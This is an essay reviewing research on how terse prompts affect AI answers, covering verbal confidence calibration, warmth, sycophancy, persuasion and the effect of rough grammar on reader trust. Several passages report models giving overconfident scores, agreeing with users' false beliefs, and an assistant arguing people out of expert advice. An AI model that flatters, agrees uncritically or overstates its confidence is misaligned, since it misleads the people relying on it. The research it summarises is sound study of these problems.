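The data don't show which explanation is right, because hedges weren't randomly assigned to answers. Models may hedge more on obscure or disputed questions, and users may check answers to those questions regardless of how the model words them. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the opening topic, the model, the length of the answer and its position in the conversation, but not for how hard each question was. They also tested one feature at a time, so the figure for hedges includes the effects of anything that tends to accompany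 them, such as disclaimers.

The records also don't show which answers were wrong, so even if hedges did cause the extra checks, users may have checked answers that were right. But the records leave out any checks made outside the chat, so the true effect on checking could be larger.

### Do models know when to hedge?

For a hedge to be informative, the model needs some idea of when it is wrong, and it has to express that idea in its answer. Researchers usually test this by asking for a percentage. (The result is called verbal confidence, to distinguish it from the probabilities a model computes internally.)

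The format can be very terse. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions with a letter and a number from 0 to 100. The questions ranged from calculations to things no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers scored the models by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

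$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here p_i is the stated probability, and y_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores 0.81, and a right one scores 0.01.

The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, where lower is better. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Picking letters at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Whether a stated confidence is useful in a terse answer therefore depends heavily on the model.

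Newer models also show the difference. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models each of 41 questions about invented financial documents three times, and requested a confidence score with every answer. The table shows two models' results when the relevant documents were mixed with many irrelevant ones.

| | Confidence of 90 or more | Confidence below 90 |
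|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 118 answers, 81% right | 5 answers, 20% right |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81 answers, 89% right | 37 answers, 62% right |

GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence in the first column was 98%, which was 17 points too high. It also gave nearly every answer the same score, which is worse for readers because it amounts to never hedging. Its few lower scores do seem informative, but only four of its mistakes received one. Fable 5 gave lower scores more often, and those answers were noticeably less reliable, so a ban on expressing doubt would remove more useful information from its answers than from Sol's.

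The test was small, and Sánchez's grading program marked some right answers wrong because they used unexpected wording. A provisional rescoring lowered the share of wrong answers with a confidence of 80 or more from 72% to about 50% across all six models. The overconfidence is therefore probably real but smaller than it first appeared.

A model's probability estimates can also be far too high and still be useful. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with an estimate for each. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compared the estimates with the results for the 87 conjectures that were suitable for the test. The average estimate was 62%, but the model settled only 10% of them. The estimates still helped separate the conjectures it settled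 from those it didn't, with a discrimination of 0.71. It settled about 5% of the conjectures it rated at 50 to 59%, and three of the eight it rated at 80 to 89%. The discrimination figure is imprecise because there were only nine successes. The estimates were also forecasts about future work, which may differ from confidence in an answer the model has already given.

A mathematician could use those estimates to choose which problem to try first, but someone who took them literally would be badly misled. Similarly, a reader who has learned that a particular model's "fairly sure" answers are wrong half the time can interpret the phrase correctly, but new readers would not know this.

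Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests that a model's stated confidence is a weak guide to whether its answer is right. Models first answered a question and rated their confidence, either as a number or by choosing one of ten labels. Later, they saw their answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without a separate reasoning stage, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with a discrimination of 0.51 to 0.68. The same models' internal probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80. The ratings usually predicted whether a model would show its answer better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran found the same pattern in four reasoning models.

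Labels and numbers did about equally badly here, so switching from one to the other would not fix the problem. Basing the displayed confidence on the model's internal probabilities would help more, but a prompt can't do this, and many products don't give developers access to those probabilities.

Models seem even less precise with hedging words. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, told 13 models to answer succinctly, with at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. This is close to a terse prompt that allows hedges. To estimate a model's actual confidence in a statement, they had it answer the same question repeatedly and counted how often the other answers contradicted the statement. They then averaged these estimates for each hedging phrase.

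The averages for the phrases were close together, so a model's choice of phrase was a weak indicator of its confidence. Most models ranked the phrases in a fairly stable order across tasks, but much of that stability came from counting "no hedge" as a phrase. Without it, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One small model showed no drop.

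If the main distinction is between hedging and not hedging, a terse answer might preserve most of the information with a single word such as "unsure", and choosing between "perhaps", "likely" and "I believe" would add little. However, the study compares hedges with how consistently the model answers, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

Models may also hedge too little even without a terse prompt. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier research that found models tend to favour decisiveness and use few hedges. A prompt that bans hedges reinforces this tendency.

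### Percentages and labels for readers

A percentage or label can replace hedging prose with a word or two and doesn't need a full sentence, but experiments on readers suggest that it isn't an ideal replacement.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, adapted the medical-question experiment to test how detailed an uncertainty signal should be. Each of the 192 participants answered eight questions using fixed answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty signal. Another saw a single percentage for the whole answer, stated by the model itself. A third saw a diagram with a percentage for each argument for or against the answer. The fourth saw the answer with individual words shaded in red, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

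| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 48.3% |
| One percentage | 76.6% | 44.9% |
| Percentage per argument | 82.0% | 48.1% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 42.7% |

None of the three displays made people's answers more accurate. The group shown a single percentage had the lowest overall accuracy, at 61.7% compared with 65.7% for the group shown no uncertainty, but this difference was not statistically significant. Shading words significantly raised overall agreement with the model, from 67.4% to 73.0%, although a warning should lower it. People may have assumed that the unshaded words had been verified.

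The diagram also led people to check the model's answers less. Those who saw it opened the model's sources on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group shown no uncertainty. They also searched the web less, even though they were less confident in their own final answers. They may have felt that the diagram meant someone had already checked the answer.

Readers may still be able to use percentages despite these null results. GPT-4o mini was already an old model, and the researchers deliberately did not select answers where its uncertainty was accurate. They also balanced the questions by correctness and by the amount of uncertainty, which would weaken any link between the two. If the percentages had little relation to correctness, even an attentive reader could not have benefited from them.

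When a model is overconfident, showing its confidence as a percentage can also make users more overconfident than showing the answer alone. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions, saw a model's answer, and answered again. Some also saw the model's confidence. Among people who saw only the answer, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 69.0% and average confidence from 66.7% to 77.7%. Among those who also saw the model's confidence, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.9% and average confidence from 68.5% to 84.5%. Both groups ended up about equally accurate, but those who saw the model's confidence were overconfident by almost 15 points, compared with about 9 for those who saw only the answer.

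Steyvers and colleagues got a better result in their reanalysis, where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The quality of the uncertainty signal probably explains the difference from these failures more than its format does.

### Do people ignore or misread the signals?

One objection to keeping hedges is that readers skip over them, and the largest experiment gives this some support. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American users of AI one screenshot each of a chatbot's correct or incorrect answer to a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most participants also saw an indicator: a "high" or "low" confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons alone, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

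On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a small difference for such an obvious signal. They did not react strongly to anything else in the screenshot either. The difference between right and wrong answers was just as small, even though the wrong ones included advice to water a snake plant every day and a maximum drug dose about three times too high.

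The type of indicator made little difference either. Initial trust was slightly higher with labels than with percentages, but this difference disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. That is unsurprising, since they no longer needed the indicator to judge the answer. A more serious limitation is that each participant saw only one answer, so they couldn't compare a "low confidence" label with others marked "high", which is when such a label is most useful. They also only rated the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether they would have checked the drug dose before taking it.

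The stronger objection is that people notice the signals but misread them. Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer is right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that is accurate, or the share that comes from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the same interview. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but assuming that the chatbot has double-checked is dangerous because it gives users a reason not to check the answer themselves.

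Words are open to misreading too, though blunt ones get through. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases:

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

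All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful. But the range from 4% to 92% is far too large to be chance, so readers probably pay at least some attention to hedges.

"Most likely" was no more effective as a warning than "I am sure". Dropping it from the caveman version of the Wi-Fi diagnosis might therefore have changed few readers' behaviour. When a terse answer needs to convey real doubt, "Not sure. Maybe 5 GHz band" would work better, and it is only six words long.

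## Warmth and neutral tone

The caveman prompt bans pleasantries as well as hedges. In the Wi-Fi example, it removes a reassuring opening sentence that adds nothing to the diagnosis. Losing such sentences could matter because a model that writes in a friendly style might give different answers, for example by agreeing with a mistaken user. Users might also accept the same answer more readily when it sounds friendly.

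### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.) The examples were 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-4o had rewritten every reply to add empathy, validation and informal wording, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. The five models ranged from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, and all are now old.

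The original and warm versions then answered the same questions, without human readers. The warm versions made more errors on all four question sets: 8.6 percentage points more on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and question sets. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average.)

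The researchers also tested for sycophancy, which they define as affirming a user's beliefs whether or not they are correct. They added a false belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." In other versions, they added a sentence about the user's mood or attitude toward the model.

| What the user's message added | Extra errors by the warm models, in points |
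|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warm models' error rates were about 7 points higher even when the user expressed no belief. General inaccuracy therefore accounts for most of the 11-point increase in the false-belief row, and a greater tendency to agree with the user accounts for only about 4 points.

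Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn this from human conversation, in which people often soften the truth or avoid contradiction to protect a relationship. If warm wording and accommodating answers occur together in the training text, strengthening one may strengthen the other. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

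### Training models to be cold

A terse prompt takes warmth away from an ordinary model, so the most relevant result comes from a control experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, but with replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Compared with the original models, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The 13-point fall was probably an extreme case, since GPT-4o and Qwen-32b stayed close to their originals and Llama-70b improved only slightly.

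The cold models mostly matched the originals in accuracy, which suggests that accuracy does not rise steadily as warmth falls. Removing the pleasantries from an ordinary model therefore probably does little to its factual accuracy. The 7.43-point loss came from adding warmth that the original models did not have, so a terse prompt is unlikely to reverse it.

The result is mildly reassuring about terse output, because the cold replies were concise as well as neutral. However, the experiment can't separate the effects of concision and neutrality. The researchers also changed the models by training them and did not test a prompt that asks for cold answers. Training the cold GPT-4o was unstable, so they had to train it more gently than the warm one, which could partly explain why it changed so little.

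Length explains very little of the difference in errors between the warm and original models. The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877. Longer answers had slightly fewer errors, by 0.32 points per 100 characters, so the 143-character gap corresponds to about half a point. Warm training still raised errors by 6.99 points after adjustment for length.

That slope describes answers that happened to be long or short. A model may write less on some kinds of question for reasons that also affect its accuracy, so the slope shouldn't be used to predict the effect of telling a model to be brief.

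### Warmth or the training itself?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the examples. The cold models are one check on this, but training on the original, unrewritten replies is a more direct one. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, using three small models and 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. The table shows changes in accuracy on the three question sets where the two papers' measures are most alike. In each cell, the first figure is for training on the original replies and the second for training on warm ones.

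| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| Trivia | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Medical exam questions | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

On average, accuracy fell by 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the drop comes mainly from the mismatch between rambling multi-turn conversations and short factual questions, and that warmth does less harm than it had seemed to.

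This conflicts with the cold control, in which training on the same kind of conversations did little damage. Model size may explain the difference, since Shi and colleagues used only small models and the cold control covered only the three largest. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations. In the earlier study, only the smallest model lost general knowledge. The training itself may therefore cause most of the harm to small models, but the cold control is still good evidence that warmth harmed the larger ones.

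A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that warmth can affect honesty even when it does not change factual accuracy. They trained the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. One version used warm replies throughout. The other matched the tone to the situation, with direct replies for mathematics, firm replies for mistaken users and warm replies for emotional support.

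Accuracy on trivia and common misconceptions changed little in either version. Another test measured whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. The warm versions scored lower than the originals in all three models, by 9 to 23 points, and lower than the versions with matched tone by 7 to 29 points. The test has only 125 items. The firm replies also differed from the warm ones in content, so tone alone may not explain the differences.

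Developers may be able to separate friendly wording from accommodating behaviour. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the link between them as geometry. The researchers estimated one direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to warmth and another that corresponds to complying with harmful requests. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the angle θ between them is given by

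$$\cos\theta = \mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{warm}} \cdot \mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{comply}}$$

A cosine near 1 means that pushing the model towards warmth also pushes it towards compliance, while a cosine near 0 means that the two can change independently. Fine-tuning reduced the cosine in all four models tested, and their wording became warmer while their behaviour became safer. This result shows that a model can be friendly without being compliant, although refusing a harmful request is different from correcting a false belief.

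### Warmth by instruction

Most users can't retrain a model and can only tell it how to write. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked for warmth in a system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation, the harm was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. But when users stated false beliefs, it was still up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b.

Shi and colleagues compared prompts that asked for different amounts of warmth. Their baseline asked for direct answers without emotional language, so it was similar in tone to a terse prompt. When they replaced it with the warm prompt from the earlier study, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on trivia fell from 73.2% to 62.0%.

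With Llama-3.1-8B, the same change lowered accuracy on medical reasoning from 43.4% to 21.7% but raised it on school mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6%. The researchers think the long, detailed warm prompt may have helped the model structure its reasoning on the mathematics problems. If so, the gain had little to do with friendliness, and the prompt may also have affected results on other tasks in ways unrelated to tone.

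A prompt can also limit warmth to where it is useful, with instructions to be empathetic about emotional content and direct about factual content. GPT-4o mini got its best trivia score with one such prompt, and its mathematics score stayed within 1.1 points of the baseline. For accuracy, this may work as well as banning warmth altogether.

Sycophancy stayed high under all eight prompts, including the direct, unemotional baseline. Even with the best prompt, GPT-4o mini gave the sycophantic answer in 89.0% of a set of forced choices, and Llama-3.1-8B in 77.2%. These are weak models by current standards, but the result shows that a model can stop flattering users and still agree with them.

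### Friendly answers in a quiz

The experiments on users change the tone of the answers but not their content. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, and the chatbot wrongly answered the *Anopheles* mosquito instead of the Champawat tigress.

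Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers rewritten with emotional words and emojis. The rewritten answers opened with "Amazing question!" and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could use the chatbot, search the web or consult other sources before answering, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

Participants agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral chatbot's (p = 0.030). In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of agreement were about 2.1 times as high for the warm chatbot (95% confidence interval roughly 1.1 to 3.9). At that ratio, a person who would accept half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about two thirds of the warm chatbot's.

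Warmth raised the odds of accepting right answers about 1.9 times, almost as much as it raised the odds of accepting wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that only the effect on wrong answers was significant, but the effect on right answers just missed significance (p = 0.057). The two estimates are too similar to suggest that warmth works differently on right and wrong answers. More likely, it makes people accept more of both, which raises overreliance and lowers underreliance.

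This could explain why accuracy did not change detectably, since extra agreement with a chatbot that is right half the time helps about as often as it hurts. As with explanations, warmth would help more often than it hurts if the model were more accurate.

The warm chatbot did not detectably change how often people checked its answers either. Checking varied mainly from person to person, and 82 participants opened websites for all six questions while 63 never did. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining how they decided whether to trust it. Three liked it and four did not, including one who complained that it was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

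Participants rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 on a seven-point scale and the warm chatbot's at 5.66, so the experiment compared a fairly friendly chatbot with a friendlier one. Caveman output probably sounds colder than either, and the effect of that extra coldness is unknown.

### A neutral assistant that persuades more

The same three researchers seemed to get the opposite result in *Personalized to Persuade*. Their 407 participants read about a fictional city that planned a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting aside money for its risks, at the expense of other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterward, participants made the decision and the rating again.

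The assistant gave everyone the same arguments in either a neutral or a warm tone. Warmth again consisted of greetings, praise and emojis. For half of the participants, the assistant also tailored its explanations to their job, studies or hobbies.

| | Fall in confidence in the experts | Switched from approving to rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
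| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

(The last column includes only people who first approved the budget.)

The neutral, untailored assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding warmth made it 7.7 points less persuasive (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.3) after adjustment for participants' characteristics. When the assistant tailored its answers, the estimate was that warmth made it more persuasive, but the effect was not significant. Averaged over both versions, warmth made almost no difference.

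The researchers suggest that the neutral assistant came across as cold but competent, which may suit a question about a flood budget. Praise can look like an attempt to persuade, and emojis can make a writer seem less competent in a formal setting. The neutral, untailored group rated the assistant's honesty and integrity highest, but the differences between groups were not significant. The warm answers were easier to read, and the effect of warmth was no longer significant once the analysis included readability. Friendliness itself may therefore not have caused the effect.

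Warmth might help a chatbot in the quiz and weaken it in the flood scenario for several reasons. People in the quiz wanted a fact, and a friendly answer may have swayed those who found conflicting sources online but still had to pick an option. In the flood scenario, participants had nothing to look up and no personal stake, and the assistant was arguing against experts. Praise may seem more suspicious from an assistant arguing for a position than from one helping with a quiz.

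The studies also measured different things. A fall in confidence in the experts is a change of attitude, while agreement in the quiz is a choice. Theّ closest equivalent to that choice in the flood study is the budget decision, where tone made no detectable difference. Among people who first approved the budget, the same share, 57%, switched to rejecting it with the neutral assistants as with the warm ones.

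A small increase in agreement would still be consistent with both these figures and the quiz results. The odds ratio for switching has a rough 95% interval of 0.6 to 1.6 here, which overlaps with the quiz's interval of 1.1 to 3.9.

The experiment shows that a plain tone can be very persuasive. More than half of the people who had accepted the experts' recommendation dropped it after a short conversation with an assistant that neither praised them nor tried to be friendly. The experiment can't show whether either tone led to better decisions, because the flood budget had no correct answer.

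### Agreement without flattery

Greetings and emojis are only one part of warmth. A model can also please users by taking their side, even in a neutral tone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested this in two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people.

In one experiment, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most people would consider them in the wrong, then read an AI response that either sided with them or did not. Those who read the supportive response rated themselves as more in the right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale. In the other experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot, and the difference was about 1 point. In both experiments, participants who received supportive responses trusted the AI more and were less willing to repair the relationship, for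 example by apologising.

The experiment with imagined disputes also varied whether the response sounded human-like or machine-like. Cheng and colleagues report that siding with the user affected readers in either style, so an impersonal tone did little to protect them.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) asked people to rate chatbots on three aspects of sycophancy. Trust was higher for chatbots that people found excited (a correlation of about 0.25) and lower for those they found obsequious, or fawning (about −0.3). Trust had almost no relation to whether people thought the chatbot agreed uncritically. These correlations can't show what caused the trust, but they suggest that people may dislike flattery more than uncritical agreement.

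In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot. They separately varied whether it was complimentary or neutral and whether it adopted the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides. They instructed the neutral version to avoid praise and use "concise, structured language", which makes it closer to terse output than the neutral chatbots in the quiz and flood studies. Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

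| | Adopts the user's opinion | Presents both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with the user made the chatbot seem less authentic when it also gave compliments, but more authentic when its tone was neutral. People who found the chatbot authentic also trusted it more, so Sun and Wang conclude that neutral agreement could lead users to trust a model too much. Compliments also created a stronger sense of human contact, which was likewise associated with more trust.

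Participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral one 4.81. The interaction between praise and agreement was only just significant (p = 0.033). The topic was also a matter of opinion, so the chatbot's agreement was not a factual error. An experiment with false beliefs and a more obvious contrast in tone would be a better test.

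In Ibrahim and colleagues' example of sycophancy, a sad user believes the Earth is flat, and the warm model expresses sympathy and then agrees. A terse model that was equally sycophantic might just write "Yes. Flat." If Sun and Wang's finding extends to questions of fact, users would find this answer more sincere, and they could no longer tell from the flattery that the model was only agreeing with them.

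## Grammar, formality and polish

An answer like "Yes. Flat." isn't a complete sentence. Rough grammar may make readers check the text more carefully and catch more mistakes. Or it may just make them trust the text less, and so reject more right answers as well as wrong ones.

### One sentence, four ways

To test polish alone, an experimenter has to change the form of an answer while keeping its advice, hedges and warmth the same. The table shows the Wi-Fi diagnosis rewritten this way.

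| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Standard | The most likely cause is that your device is using the 5 GHz band. |
| Telegraphic | Most likely cause: device using 5 GHz band. |
| Misspelled | The most likley cause is that your devise is useing the 5 GHz band. |
| Informal | Most likely it's cos your device is on the 5 GHz band. |

The telegraphic version keeps the hedge, but it is six words shorter, so it doesn't separate grammar from length completely.

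Caveman prompts produce text like the second version. Most experiments on rough text use versions closer to the third or fourth, or change only how the letters look, so they give only indirect evidence about terse output.

### Why easy text seems truer

The usual argument that rough text lowers belief depends on processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. It has four steps:

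1. Some statements take less effort to read and understand than others.
2. Readers notice the ease but often don't know where it comes from.
3. Familiar statements are also easy to process, so readers treat ease as a sign that a statement is true.
4. Rough text takes more effort, so it should seem less true even when it makes the same claim.

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. The students judged statements true more often when they appeared in highly visible colours, such as blue and red, than in fainter ones, such as yellow and light blue. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

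Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, found a similar effect and compared it with a stronger one. Participants rated trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). The text had high or low contrast with its background, and participants had already read half of the statements in different words. The truth ratings came from 132 people in the first experiment and 102 in the second.

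| Average truth rating | High contrast | Low contrast | Repeated fact | New fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 4.36 | 4.26 | 4.52 | 4.09 |
| Second experiment | 4.32 | 4.08 | 4.61 | 3.79 |

Repeating a statement affected how true people judged it to be three to four times as much as visual contrast did. Vogel and colleagues conclude that judgments of truth depend more on how easily people understand a statement than on how easily they can see it.

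Telegraphic text is legible, so any effect on belief would probably come from how easy its meaning is to grasp. If readers have to work out the missing words, they might believe the text less, and this effect could be larger than that of printing it in a faint colour. But a good fragment can be easier to understand than a long sentence, and by the same reasoning readers might then believe it more. Wording can affect how true a statement seems. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which people judged aphorisms more accurate when they rhymed.

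Readers can also learn to interpret ease differently. Vogel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people first learned that high-contrast statements were usually false. They then became less likely to believe statements they had seen before, which reverses the usual effect. In other experiments, people discounted the influence of repetition on what they liked once they noticed it. Someone who has turned on a caveman prompt knows why the answers are rough, and may discount the roughness too.

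### Does difficulty make people think?

Under a competing theory, rough text could be useful because difficulty reading it prompts people to reason more carefully instead of relying on intuition.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2007 experiment in which Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who read the problems in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 of the three on average, compared with 1.90 for those who read them in a normal font.

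*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Across all 7,367 participants, people solved an average of 1.43 problems with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard-to-read one. The 95% confidence interval for the hard-to-read font's effect runs from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more, which rules out a gain close to the original 0.55. The font didn't help more able participants either, although some defenders of the theory had suggested it would.

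The original result seems to have been a fluke of a small sample. Nearly all the difference came from one problem, which 16 of 20 students solved in the hard-to-read font and 4 of 20 solved in the normal one. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it.

People took slightly longer with the hard-to-read font, at 53 seconds compared with 50, but slower reading isn't good evidence of more careful thinking. Meyer and colleagues think difficult fonts may help people remember text but not reason about it.

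Alter and colleagues had also found that a difficult font improved people's judgments of syllogisms (short logical arguments) by 0.64 standard deviations. In Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, the effect was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.01), according to FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2021) found no benefit on either kind of problem, whatever the participants' ability with numbers.

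The record isn't entirely negative. In *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample*, Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017) studied the tendency to choose differently when the same options are presented as gains or losses. They report the reduction described in the title, but also no reliable effect on four framing tasks.

Fragmented grammar might still help readers notice when ideas don't fit together, because they have to work out the connection themselves, whereas a bad font only makes the words harder to see. However, the general claim that difficulty triggers careful reasoning can no longer support this idea.

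### Less trust or better judgment

If rough text does make readers warier, the benefit depends on which answers they stop accepting. The table uses invented numbers for a model that is right 80% of the time.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished text | 90% | 70% | 78% |
| Rough text, equal fall | 75% | 55% | 69% |
| Rough text, larger fall for wrong answers | 87% | 45% | 81% |

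If readers' acceptance of right and wrong answers falls equally, by 15 points, they can tell the two apart no better or worse than before, and overall accuracy drops by nine points. Readers become better judges only if their acceptance of wrong answers falls more than their acceptance of right ones.

In psychology, "response bias" means a general shift towards accepting or rejecting, and "sensitivity" means discrimination. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* criticises the early font experiments for measuring only the proportion of correct judgments and ignoring response bias. The experiment with coloured statements seems to have produced response bias. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, people judged the legible statements true more than half the time, whether or not they were.

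Rough grammar probably won't help readers tell wrong answers from right ones. A prompt that tells the model to write like a caveman roughens every answer, so the grammar, like a hedge on every answer, doesn't show which ones are wrong. To spot those, readers would have to get better at checking the content.

Changing how a chatbot presents its advice can, at least in principle, lead users to follow fewer of its incorrect answers without following fewer of its correct ones. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers followed 84.7% of the chatbots' correct answers and 58.7% of their incorrect ones in the less ambiguous cases. With a chatbot that framed its advice as coming from a health department, they followed 90.5% of the correct answers and only 9.1% of the incorrect ones. The researchers think the authoritative framing interrupted the workers'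 habit of accepting advice and gave them time to spot errors.

If that explanation is right, the official tone made people more careful, and rough text would be an odd way to get the same result. The percentages match 19 of 21 correct answers and 1 of 11 incorrect ones, though, so the counts are probably small and a few different decisions would change the percentages a lot.

### Typos and slang

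Spelling mistakes reduce trust in online text. Witchel, Thompson and colleagues (2020) asked 301 people to rate excerpts of health information from a forum. Misspellings lowered ratings of trustworthiness by 8.86 points, inappropriate capital letters by 6.41, and both together by 14.33. The combined drop is close to the sum of the separate ones, so readers seem to count each kind of flaw separately. However, the participants were rating text that seemed to come from other people, and mistakes may be a better sign of a person's care or education than of a language model's.

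An older chatbot experiment found a weaker effect. In *Is Making Mistakes Human?* (2021), Bührke, Brendel and colleagues had 228 people book an electric bike through a scripted chatbot rather than a language model. Some versions made typing errors such as "Heloo", and some also had a name, a friendly introduction and emoticons.

Service quality ratings were lower when the chatbot made typing errors (4.04 versus 4.25 for the plain chatbot, and 5.02 versus 5.41 for the friendly one), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The friendly design raised ratings by about a point. The errors made the chatbot seem less human, and participants blamed its developers, calling typos "a sign of unprofessionalism". Users who ask for caveman output have no developer to blame for the style, and the output normally has no spelling mistakes.

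The closest experiment with language models varied their register. For *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang. Participants watched short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, they could accept a suggestion supposedly from a language model or work out the answer themselves. One model wrote in standard American English and the other in the participant's own dialect or slang.

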